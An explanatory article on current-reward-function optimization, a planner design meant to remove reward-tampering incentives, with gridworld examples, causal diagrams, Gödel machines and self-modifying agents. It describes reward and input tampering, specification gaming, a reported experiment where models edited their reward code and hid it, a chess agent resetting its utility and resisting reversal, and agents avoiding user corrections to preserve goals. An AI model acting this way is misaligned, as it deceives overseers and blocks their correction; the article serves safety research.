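# Evaluating plans with the current reward function to remove tampering incentives

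## How a planning agent scores the future, and where tampering enters

Current-reward-function optimization is a design for planning agents that aims to remove their incentive to interfere with their own reward. A planning agent predicts the consequences of many possible plans and picks the plan whose predicted consequences score highest. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that builds agents around a numerical reward, the score is usually the total reward the agent expects to receive. A program computes this reward from information about the world, so an agent that can alter the program or corrupt the information may get a high reward without doing its job. Researchers call such interference reward tampering.

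One response to tampering is to guard the reward program better. Another is to change what the planner scores, so that it gains nothing by tampering even when tampering is easy. The planner can score every future it predicts with its current reward function, or compute utility from its model of the world instead of from raw observations.

### The planner's loop

Suppose a robot has to move a cup to a marked spot. The planner in *LaLa-World* (2026), a recent robotics system, runs each candidate action sequence step by step through a world model, a learned or given model that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The planner then measures how far each predicted end state is from the goal and selects the sequence whose predicted end state is closest.

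Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, give the general form, with a reward function in place of a distance:

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H}} \sum_{i=0}^{H} R(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $P$ is the world model, $R$ is the reward function and $H$ is the number of steps the planner simulates. The planner searches for the action sequence with the largest total reward. It cannot try every sequence, so it samples a batch, simulates each one, keeps the few with the highest totals and samples the next batch around those. After a few rounds, it takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the resulting state and plans again from there. Engineers call this replanning loop model predictive control.

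The world model $P$ and the reward function $R$ are separate parts. Liu and colleagues use this separation to use one world model for many tasks, changing only the reward function. The separation also matters for tampering, because it lets a designer have the planner score a predicted future with any available reward function, including one that would no longer be running in that future.

Planners of this kind are still limited. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that received only the first observation and imagined five steps ahead succeeded in 23% of episodes. Observing and replanning after every step raised that to 30%. Imagining thirty steps ahead without new observations gave 36%. A planner this short-sighted would miss most elaborate tampering schemes, but only because it can't plan far enough ahead, and that ability is improving.

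### Intended, implemented and observed reward

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The state can be as small as the positions of dirt and furniture, for a robot vacuum cleaner, or as large as the whole universe. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The standard agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected sum of rewards up to the last step, $m$:

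$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R_i \;\Big|\; s_t, \pi\Big)$$

"Expected" means averaged over the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, whereas textbooks usually assume a single, correct reward function. The intended reward function would reward exactly the task the designers want done. The implemented reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. If $\Theta$ stands for the adjustable settings of a reward function, the intended reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ and the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. The settings $\Theta_t$ have a time index because the designers may correct the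 program while the agent is running, and the agent may also change it.

The $R_i$ in the standard agent's sum are observed rewards. The agent predicts the rewards it will receive from whatever program is producing them at that time. A future in which that program always outputs the maximum therefore scores extremely well, and the score is not a mistake, because the agent would receive those rewards.

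### Tampering with the function, tampering with its input

Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical household device that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent inside works out that it can write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that is always at the maximum. This is reward function tampering. Designers hope that the implemented reward function will match the intended one, or come to match it, under certain conditions, which typically include the agent leaving the source code alone. Under the paper's definition, an agent tampers with the function when it influences it by making one of those conditions fail. Corrupting the human feedback from which a reward function is learned therefore counts as tampering (feedback tampering), but an ordinary correction by the user does not.

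Suppose a self-driving car is rewarded for reaching its destination. It discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. The reward program is unchanged, but it receives a false position. This is an example of input tampering, in which an agent pushes the relation between the facts that matter for the task and the reward function's inputs outside its intended range. The definition refers to an intended range because some variation is harmless. For example, a robot changes what its camera shows when it turns its head. The extreme case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent set its own observations to anything it likes.

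Both cases differ from exploiting a badly written reward function. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. In a boat-racing game, another agent got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. In both examples, the reward function ran as written, on true information. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing, so an agent with no incentive to tamper would still behave the same way.

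The line between gaming and tampering is not perfectly clear. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a special kind of gaming, because the reward function is flawed in relying on an input that the agent can falsify. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. They classify this as gaming, but it looks at least as much like tampering, since the hand interfered with what the evaluator could see. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses the same split between tampering with the function and tampering with its input, and keeps reward gaming separate from both.

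When Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021, agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained language models in a series of environments that rewarded milder misbehaviour, such as flattery and doctoring a checklist, then gave them access to a version of their own code. Some models modified their reward function and even altered a file to hide what they had done. These models were not planners of the kind described above, so the result is evidence more of what AI systems can do than of what a planner's score favours.

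### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the incentive numerically with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one tile at a time. The board holds rocks, a diamond and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to the goal area.

Three special tiles make tampering possible. Two of them hold the settings of the implemented reward function, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each setting is either −1 or +1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. The third is the user. When the agent visits the user's tile, the settings go to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At every step the agent observes

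$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designers got the reward function wrong at first, so the run begins with rocks rewarded and diamonds penalized. They are counting on the agent to pass the user and pick up the correction, and not to steer around the user or visit the tiles that hold the settings.

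The formula gives the following reward per step, depending on what is in the goal area:

| Implemented reward function | One diamond | One rock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (diamond −1, rock +1) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After visiting the user (diamond +1, rock −1) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After tampering (both +1) | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Every object on the board adds to the total only when both parameters are +1. The agent receives the reward again at each step, so a detour of a few moves to flip a parameter gains more reward than it loses if enough of the run remains. An optimal agent that maximizes observed reward therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0.

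Under the rules of the board, stepping on a tile and flipping a number is an ordinary change of state, like pushing a rock. It counts as tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as the reward function and have conditions in mind for how it may change. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in general, a standard Markov decision process without this extra labelling provides no fact about whether the agent has tampered.

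### Reading a causal influence diagram

A gridworld shows that one agent tampers in one setting. To argue that a design removes the incentive to tamper across many settings, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of what can affect what in a decision problem. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are the utilities it maximizes (for a reinforcement learning agent, its rewards), and round nodes are everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

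*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. In the diagram, arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and from the payment to his utility. Another arrow runs from his decision to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The payment is therefore an instrumental goal, something he has reason to bring about because it raises his utility, while the destruction of the car is a side effect.

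In general, an event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path, following the arrows, from a decision to a utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved this for diagrams with a single decision, including the choice of a whole policy. The paper's definition isolates a decision's effect through one variable $X$. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy, expected utility changes when $X$ takes the value it would have had under some decision $d$ and everything else stays as it is under that policy.

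In the diagram for a modifiable reward function, the agent's first action $A_1$ can reach the next reward $R_2$ in two ways:

- $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by changing the state of the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward;
- $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, by changing the implemented reward function.

Input tampering affects the reward through a separate path. The action changes how the observation relates to the world, which changes the observation and, in turn, the reward. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to limit multi-step reward hacking, applies the same theorem to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and finds that every later state and reward lies on a path that starts at the agent's current action.

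When every path from a variable to the utilities passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of a system that recommends calorie intake using the step count from a fitness tracker. The step count affects the user's fitness only through the recommendation, so better tracker firmware would help the system only because the count would then reveal more about how active the user is.

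The graph alone can rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires the probabilities and reward values, as in the table above. If no path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility, then either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change any utility, whatever the probabilities and reward values and however capable the agent. An arrow means only that one thing may depend on another, so a path does not guarantee an incentive. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by tampering, even though the path through $\Theta_2$ is still in the diagram. The theorem's other half is that any diagram with a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility has a real incentive for some choice of probabilities and reward values. The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is compared with others.

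All of this depends on the diagram being right. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that modelers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that errors in it can make the safety analysis wrong. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Someone who drew the diagram from the rules of the game would leave out the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score, and would wrongly conclude that a score-maximizing agent could not gain by rewriting that program.

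## Scoring predicted futures with the present reward function

A planner that maximizes observed reward scores each predicted state with the reward program that would be running by then. If it is planning at step $k$ of a run that ends at step $m$, it maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Current-reward-function optimization changes one subscript:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

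In the first sum, the state $S_t$ and the settings $\Theta_t$ both vary over time, so the planner can raise the total by bringing about better states or settings that give higher rewards. In the second, the planner applies the current settings, $\Theta_k$, to every state it predicts, so only better states raise the total. The world model can still predict that a plan would rewrite the reward program at some later step and that large rewards would follow, but the planner leaves those rewards out of the score.

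Scoring predicted futures with the present reward function removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the reward $R_2$ in the causal influence diagram, and therefore the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. A longer path can remain, because a changed reward function may change the agent's later actions. How much this path matters depends on whether the planner takes those changes into account.

The reward function also has to be state-based. Everitt and colleagues use this term to mean that the reward for a time step depends only on the state at that step, not on the reward function in force by then. A function that rewarded the agent for later having a reward function with generous settings would restore the incentive to tamper.

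### Why the agent cannot change the function it is using

An agent acting at step $k$ can influence $\Theta_{k+1}$ and everything after it. It might score even higher if it could also alter $\Theta_k$, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it cannot, because $\Theta_k$ comes before the action at step $k$.

This protection depends on the planner scoring every simulated future with the present reward function. Suppose the reward program is stored in a file, and the planner reads that file inside each simulated future to score it. In a future where the agent has edited the file, the planner would read the edited version and go back to maximizing observed reward. To prevent this, the planner has to load the file once, before it starts simulating, and use that copy throughout.

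At step $k+1$ the agent plans again, this time with $\Theta_{k+1}$. If someone has replaced the reward function since step $k$, the agent pursues whatever the new one rewards. Designers can therefore still correct the function, although an agent that foresees a correction may have reason to resist it.

The argument from timing also assumes that the planner can compute the present reward function. Suppose the designers define the reward as whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. No planner could fully simulate such a society, so it would have to reason about what the society would decide. Now suppose that the society, while deliberating, simulates the agent, and that the simulated agent can break out and interfere. The real and simulated agents run the same program, so they choose alike. By choosing to interfere, the agent would in effect make the ideal society easy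 to please, and it would have some control over the output of $\Theta_k$ even though $\Theta_k$ came first. The case is far-fetched, but it shows that the order of events protects the function only if its output doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent will do.

### Ten steps, with and without a switch

A constructed example shows how much the two scores can differ. An agent has ten steps left. Its present reward function gives +1 for each step that a diamond is in the goal area and −1 for each step that a rock is there, starting on the step after the object arrives.

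Under plan A, the agent spends two steps pushing a diamond into the goal area, which leaves eight rewarded steps. Under plan B, it spends one step on a switch that changes the reward for rocks to +10, then two steps pushing a rock into the goal area, which leaves seven. Under plan C, it uses the switch and then pushes the diamond into the goal area.

| Plan | Paid steps | Observed reward | Score by the present function |
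|---|---|---|---|
| A: diamond | 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| B: switch, then rock | 7 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 7 × (−1) = −7 |
| C: switch, then diamond | 7 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 7 × 1 = 7 |

An agent that maximizes observed reward chooses plan B, while one that scores predicted states with the present reward function chooses plan A. Both can use the same world model and make the same predictions, including that plan B would deliver 70 units of reward. They differ only in whether they score a plan by the reward it would deliver or by the value the present function assigns to its predicted states.

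Increasing the reward that the switch assigns to rocks doesn't change the second agent's score for plan B. If rocks gave a reward of a million per step after the switch, the observed reward would be seven million, but the present function would still give −7. The first agent, by contrast, prefers plan B as soon as the switch raises the reward for rocks above 8/7 per step, since seven rewards of 8/7 equal eight rewards of 1.

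Plan C shows that, for the second agent, using the switch is only a detour that wastes a step, much like walking to an empty corner of the board. If the switch lay on the way to the diamond and pressing it took no extra time, the plan would score 8 whether or not the agent pressed it. The planner would then have no incentive either to tamper or to avoid tampering.

That indifference can cause harm because a real planner usually takes one action and then plans again, whereas the table treats each plan as a fixed list of ten actions. Once the planner had pressed the switch, it would make its next plan with a function that gives +10 for rocks, and it would fetch one.

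### From the reward box to the planner

Engineers could put the utility calculation in a box that observes the world and sends rewards to a learning agent. The agent would learn to predict the box's output and choose actions that raise it, which could include opening the box and rewiring it. Armour would protect the box only until the agent could get through it, and Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to stop increasingly capable agents indefinitely. Penalizing the agent for touching the box, or training it to believe that nobody can open it, leaves it with the same reason to find a way around these measures.

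The planner can instead score each predicted future with the current reward function and pick the plan with the highest score. If a plan involves changing the reward function, the planner still scores the resulting future with the current version, which assigns no reward to the change itself. The agent therefore maximizes the current function rather than whatever reward a future version would output.

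Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called agents of this kind observation-utility maximizers. Their utility function $U$ takes a whole interaction history, meaning the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to the end of the run, and assigns it a number. At step $k$ the agent chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\, U(h)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ ranges over the complete histories that could follow. The agent weights the utility of each possible history by its probability and picks the action with the best average. $U$ belongs to the agent's decision rule, so a history in which the agent later damages some reward device gets its number from the same $U$ as every other history.

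Dewey objected that reinforcement learning can rank histories only by the rewards in them. In one history from the ten-step example, the camera records the agent pushing a diamond into the goal area, and the rewards add up to 8. In another, it records the agent pressing the switch and fetching a rock, and the rewards add up to 70. A reward maximizer compares only these totals, so it prefers the second history. An observation-utility maximizer can also use the camera images, so its designers can give the second history a low utility.

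The formula allows designers to write such a function but does not require it. Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that $U$ can always be the sum of the rewards in the history, which makes the agent an ordinary reward maximizer again. Dewey's formula therefore gives designers more freedom but does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Heinisch considers the approach strictly safer than specifying rewards but also strictly harder, since someone must describe in advance which patterns in the world are valuable. Dewey also proposed agents that learn their utility function as they go, which raises other problems.

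Dewey also wrote that reinforcement learners maximize expected observed reward by definition, but this is too broad. It is true of a planner that scores plans by predicted reward. When engineers train a neural network by reinforcement learning, though, the reward is a signal that adjusts the network, and the trained network need not predict or pursue reward. Moving the calculation into the planner solves a problem for agents that have a planner and an explicit score.

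### The Gödel machine's rule

The idea is older than Dewey's paper. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Such a program could rewrite its own goal, so Schmidhuber needed a rule for deciding which rewrites to allow.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function $u$. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it would be worthwhile. Slightly simplified, the theorem it has to prove is

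$$u[s \text{ with switchbit} = 1,\; Env] \;>\; u[s \text{ with switchbit} = 0,\; Env]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine at the moment of the switch and $Env$ is the state of the environment. The new program takes over if the switchbit is set to 1, while the old code keeps running and searching for better rewrites if it stays at 0. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and initial search method.

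The same $u$, the machine's present utility function, appears on both sides. Schmidhuber considers a rewrite that would install a "bogus" utility function with big rewards in the near future. Those rewards cannot justify the rewrite, because the theorem compares the two options using the present function. A program that pursues the bogus function would normally score lower on the present one.

The rule still permits some changes of goal. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips has programmers who can read its code and will switch it off unless it cares about their welfare. It might make more paperclips in the long run by adopting a utility function that gives their welfare some weight, because a promise alone would not bind its future self. If it could prove that the change would lead to more paperclips, it would make the change. A planner that scores with its present reward function may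 also benefit from changing that function whenever other people respond to what the function is. The design removes the direct gain from switching to a function that gives higher rewards, but it cannot rule out every useful side effect of switching.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, which replaces "greater than" with "at least as great as". The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change would not lower expected utility under its current utility function. It could therefore make pointless changes, including changes to the utility function itself.

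Requiring a proof makes the machine cautious, but it also forces the machine to ignore some real improvements, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, since humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. The risk of approving a bad rewrite seems more serious. The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a bogus utility function is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, warn that a system with too much power to reason about itself quickly becomes inconsistent, while one with too little cannot approve even obviously good rewrites.

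An ordinary planner avoids this difficulty because it compares options by the same standard as the Gödel machine but uses estimated totals instead of proofs. Its choices are therefore only as good as its world model.

A larger gap in the Gödel machine's protection comes from the utility function itself. The typical one that Schmidhuber gives is the expected sum of future reward inputs:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

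Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward the machine receives at time $\tau$, $T$ is the end of its life, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment responds. A machine with this $u$ would not replace its goal of maximizing reward inputs with an easier one. But it would rewrite itself to take over whatever sends those inputs if it could prove that doing so raised their sum. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two bits of memory both equal 1, and assumes that only outside inputs can change those bits. This prevents the machine from writing the bits directly, but not from interfering with the outside source.

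Schmidhuber describes how such a machine might end up in some "uninteresting environments", where it gets the most reward by repeating a single action that stimulates its pleasure centre, as fast as possible and forever. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Every step is justified under its present utility function. Current-reward-function optimization therefore needs both Schmidhuber's rule and a function that depends on more than the reward received, which is why $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ takes the state of the world as its input.

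### Judging each future by the goals held then

An agent could instead evaluate each future with the utility function it will have at that time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls such an agent hedonistic and proves what it will do.

In their model every action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. The agent can pick any function whose values lie between 0 and 1. This deliberately overstates what a real agent could do to itself. A discount factor $\gamma$, somewhere between 0 and 1, makes utility count for less the later it comes. If $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history after the next action and the observation that follows it, the hedonistic value of action $a_t$ is

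$$Q^{\text{he}}(h\,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he}}(h')\big]$$

$V^{\text{he}}$ is the value of continuing from there, calculated the same way. The agent scores $h'$ with $u_{t+1}$, the function it has just chosen. An agent that scores with its present function would use $u_t$ here and for every later step.

Now let $u'$ be the utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The proof that a hedonistic agent should adopt it is short:

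1. Writing out the recursion turns the agent's value into a discounted sum, with one utility for each future step.
2. Every utility is at most 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.
3. A policy that chooses $u'$ at every step makes each of those utilities exactly 1, so its value is exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no other policy can beat it.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum total utility is 10. If an agent expects honest work to yield a utility of 0.6 per step, its expected total is 6, so it switches to $u'$. Honest work could match the switch only if it already guaranteed the maximum utility at every step. The proof holds for any choice of the worldly half of the action, because all actions are equally good once the agent has adopted $u'$.

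The 2016 paper illustrates this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent types in its moves and gets back a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function returns the latest reward. The designers expect it to apply its intelligence to chess, but it finds a bug that lets it submit a command resetting its own utility function to a constant 1. After that, it can gain only by preventing anyone from changing the function back.

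Everitt and colleagues regard this as the most troubling outcome for self-modifying agents, because an agent that cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function could be hard to stop. The agent might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and the theorem does not establish which would happen.

An agent that scores futures with its initial utility function would leave the command alone, provided that it foresees how the command would affect its play. After the command, any move would satisfy the agent, so it would play worse chess. If its expected utility per step, measured by the initial function, fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the total would drop from 6 to 1. The designers wouldn't have to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because a blanket penalty would also deter useful changes, such as a rewrite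 that makes the agent's code run faster without affecting what it does.

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) had earlier studied agents that can modify their own code. They based these agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. They compared agents that seek reward, a particular goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. In a thought experiment they called the Simpleton Gambit, an agent is offered extremely high reward if it modifies itself so that it can only ever take one default action.

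Heinisch considered a version of this offer for agents whose utility function can change, where the simpleton's utility function gives it the maximum utility forever. An agent that adds up its utility at each step, measured by the function it has at that step, is essentially the hedonistic agent. It accepts if the later gain outweighs the utility it loses on the current step, measured by its present function. An agent that judges its whole life by the function it will have at the end always accepts.

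Heinisch nevertheless preferred the agent that adds up experienced utility, comparing it to people who choose bliss over keeping their options open, and invited readers to find its flaws. The objection to an agent that judges by its present function was that it would act as if that function were permanent, and so make plans it would predictably abandon. One reader replied with a design that judges by the present function but foresees that it will later choose by another, and this agent turns the offer down. According to Everitt and colleagues, Orseau and Ring's own paper already contained value functions equivalent to this combination.

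Whether an agent accepts an offer depends on the form of the offer as well as the agent's design. Scoring with the present utility function protects an agent from an offer to change that function, because the present function assigns no value to the utility promised under the new one. But if the offer is of real reward, and the present function values reward, the same agent has good reason to accept. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the offer as one of real reward and concludes that a utility maximizer would take it.

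### Flaws in the function and falsehoods in its input

Any mistake in the present reward function carries over into the planner's score. A planner that used the Lego robot's reward function would still flip the red block over, because flipping the block doesn't change the function. Everitt and colleagues state that removing the incentive to tamper does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

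If the reward function is bad enough, an agent that doesn't tamper can do worse than one that does. In the gridworld, the initial function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds, and the board has one of each. A planner that kept this function for the whole run would bring in only the rock, for an intended reward of −1 per step. The tampering agent brings in both, for an intended reward of 0, though it also fails to do the intended task.

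Scoring with the present function also gives no protection against false input, because an agent can keep its utility function and still inflate the rewards fed into it. The chess agent's initial utility function returns the reward the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not stop such an agent from altering the chess program to send high rewards for games the agent isn't winning.

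A small change to the ten-step example shows the same thing. Suppose the present reward function counts diamonds in the image from a camera pointed at the goal area, and the agent spends one step taping a picture of a diamond over the lens. The remaining nine steps are all rewarded, so the observed reward and the score by the present function are both 9, compared with 8 for fetching the real diamond. Both formulas favour the picture, and they agree because $\Theta$ never changes.

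## Whether the planner anticipates its own changed goals

A planner has to predict its own later actions as well as the world's response to them. Usually it can assume that it will carry on with the plan it has chosen. But if its reward function changes at step three, it will use the new function to choose actions from step four onwards, and those actions may undo the earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that pushes rocks into the goal area until its reward function changes, then clears them out to make room for diamonds. Such an agent is time-inconsistent because its later choices serve a different objective from its earlier ones.

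A planner that scores every future with its present reward function can be designed either to anticipate later changes to that function or to ignore them. A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) planner predicts that at each later step it will follow whatever reward function it has then. A TI-ignoring planner assumes it will keep choosing by its present function until the end of the run. Both score the predicted states with the present function, so they can differ only in which states they predict.

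### The two algorithms

The TI-ignoring planner is the simpler one. At step $t$ it goes through the possible policies and calculates for each

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta_t) \;\Big|\; s_t, \pi\Big]$$

where $\theta_t$ is the reward function it has now. It then takes the action that the best policy recommends. Its world model has to predict states but never reward functions, because no later function appears in the calculation.

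The TI-considering planner can't search through whole policies in this way, because it controls only its present action. Its later selves will make their own choices by their own reward functions. It therefore works backwards from the end of the run:

1. For the last decision, it takes every possible state together with every possible reward function, and finds the action that this function favours in this state.
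2. For the decision before that, it does the same, now taking into account what the last decision will be.
3. It repeats this until it reaches the present step, where it picks the action that its present function favours, given the choices it has predicted for all its later selves.

In symbols, the value of action $a_k$ at step $k$ is

$$Q^{*}(s_k, \theta_k, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta_k) \;\Big|\; s_k, \theta_k, a_k, \pi^{*}_{k+1:m}\Big]$$

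and the policy for that step takes the action with the highest $Q^{*}$. The term $\pi^{*}_{k+1:m}$ stands for the policies that the planner has already worked out for the later steps. Game theorists use the same procedure, backward induction, for games in which players move in turn.

Backward induction needs more computation and a world model that can predict how the reward function will change. The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld has only four possible reward functions, since each of the two settings is either −1 or +1. A large learned reward model has too many possible settings to list, so a practical TI-considering planner would have to approximate.

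### Past the user or round the user

The two planners behave differently in the following constructed example. An agent has ten steps left. Its current reward function wrongly gives +1 for each step that a rock is in the goal area and −1 for each step that a diamond is there, starting on the step after the object arrives. The short route to the rock crosses the user's tile, where the user swaps the two values. On this route, the agent meets the user on its first step and could have the rock in place after its second. Going around the user, it needs four steps to put the rock in place. After meeting the user, the agent would need two more steps to bring in the diamond instead.

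| Route | TI-ignoring prediction | Score | TI-considering prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | Rock in place for 8 steps | +8 | Diamond in place for 7 steps | −7 |
| Round the user | Rock in place for 6 steps | +6 | Rock in place for 6 steps | +6 |
| Standing still | Nothing in place | 0 | Nothing in place | 0 |

The TI-ignoring planner heads past the user. Its prediction is wrong, because the user corrects the reward function on the way, and the planner then makes a new plan and fetches the diamond. This run is worth +7 by the intended reward function. The TI-considering planner predicts all of this correctly and goes around the user, which is worth −6 by the intended function. If there were no way around, it would stand still for the whole run, because 0 is better than −7.

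The TI-ignoring planner predicts less accurately but does better here only because its initial reward function was wrong. If the initial function were right and the tile held a fault that swapped the values, the numbers would be the same, but the TI-considering planner would avoid the fault and earn +6, while the TI-ignoring planner would walk into it and end up with −7.

Everitt and colleagues find the same difference in their gridworld, where the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles that hold the settings, and gathers rocks. An optimal TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor flips the settings, and eventually gathers diamonds as intended. But it meets the user only because the user is in its way. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would never learn about the mistake.

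### What each planner gains by influencing its reward function

For a TI-considering planner, one path still runs from the agent's action through its next reward function to a reward:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent's present action can change its reward function, which then changes its next action and the state that follows. The planner scores that state with the present reward function, so the later reward function matters to its plan.

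Everitt and colleagues show that, under three conditions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering planner can have for its reward function is to preserve it. They use "preserve" fairly loosely, since the planner will accept any later function as long as every action that is best by the later function is also best by the present one. For example, it would have no reason to prevent someone from doubling all the rewards.

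A TI-ignoring planner plans as if its current reward function will determine $A_2$, whatever happens to $\Theta_2$. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, and therefore the last path from the reward function to the score. Under two of the same three conditions, the planner then has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, whether by corrupting it, protecting it, or seeking or avoiding a correction.

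The conditions concern the reward function's relation to the rest of the world: it has to be private, uninformative and state-based.

**Private.** The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails when others can read the agent's goals and respond to them, as the paperclip machine's programmers could. An agent that outsiders can inspect might also adopt a reward function with an enormous penalty for giving in to threats, to deter blackmailers. TI-ignoring planners need this condition too, because other people's responses change the world without going through the agent's later choices. Privacy may be the hardest of the three conditions to guarantee, because developers inspect and test their systems and use the results to decide what to do with them.

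The reward function must be **uninformative**, meaning that once the agent knows the current state and its own action, the function must not help it predict what happens next. Suppose a user switches a delivery robot's function to favour the north gate whenever the south gate is about to close. The robot can then use its own reward function to predict that the south gate will close. A TI-considering planner might tamper with its function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring planner does not need this condition, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at their reward functions.

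The **state-based** requirement is that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Well-meaning designers could violate it by adding a penalty for any change to the reward function. Even a TI-ignoring planner would then have a reason to resist its user's corrections, because each correction would directly lower its score.

Everitt and colleagues accept that the three conditions will often hold only partly. They recommend checking them case by case and note that all three would be easy to miss without drawing the causal diagram.

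### Proofs that a foresighted agent keeps its goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, before these diagrams existed, that almost any goal-seeking system would try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. The argument assumes that the system foresees how a change of goal would change its behaviour, so it applies only to TI-considering planners.

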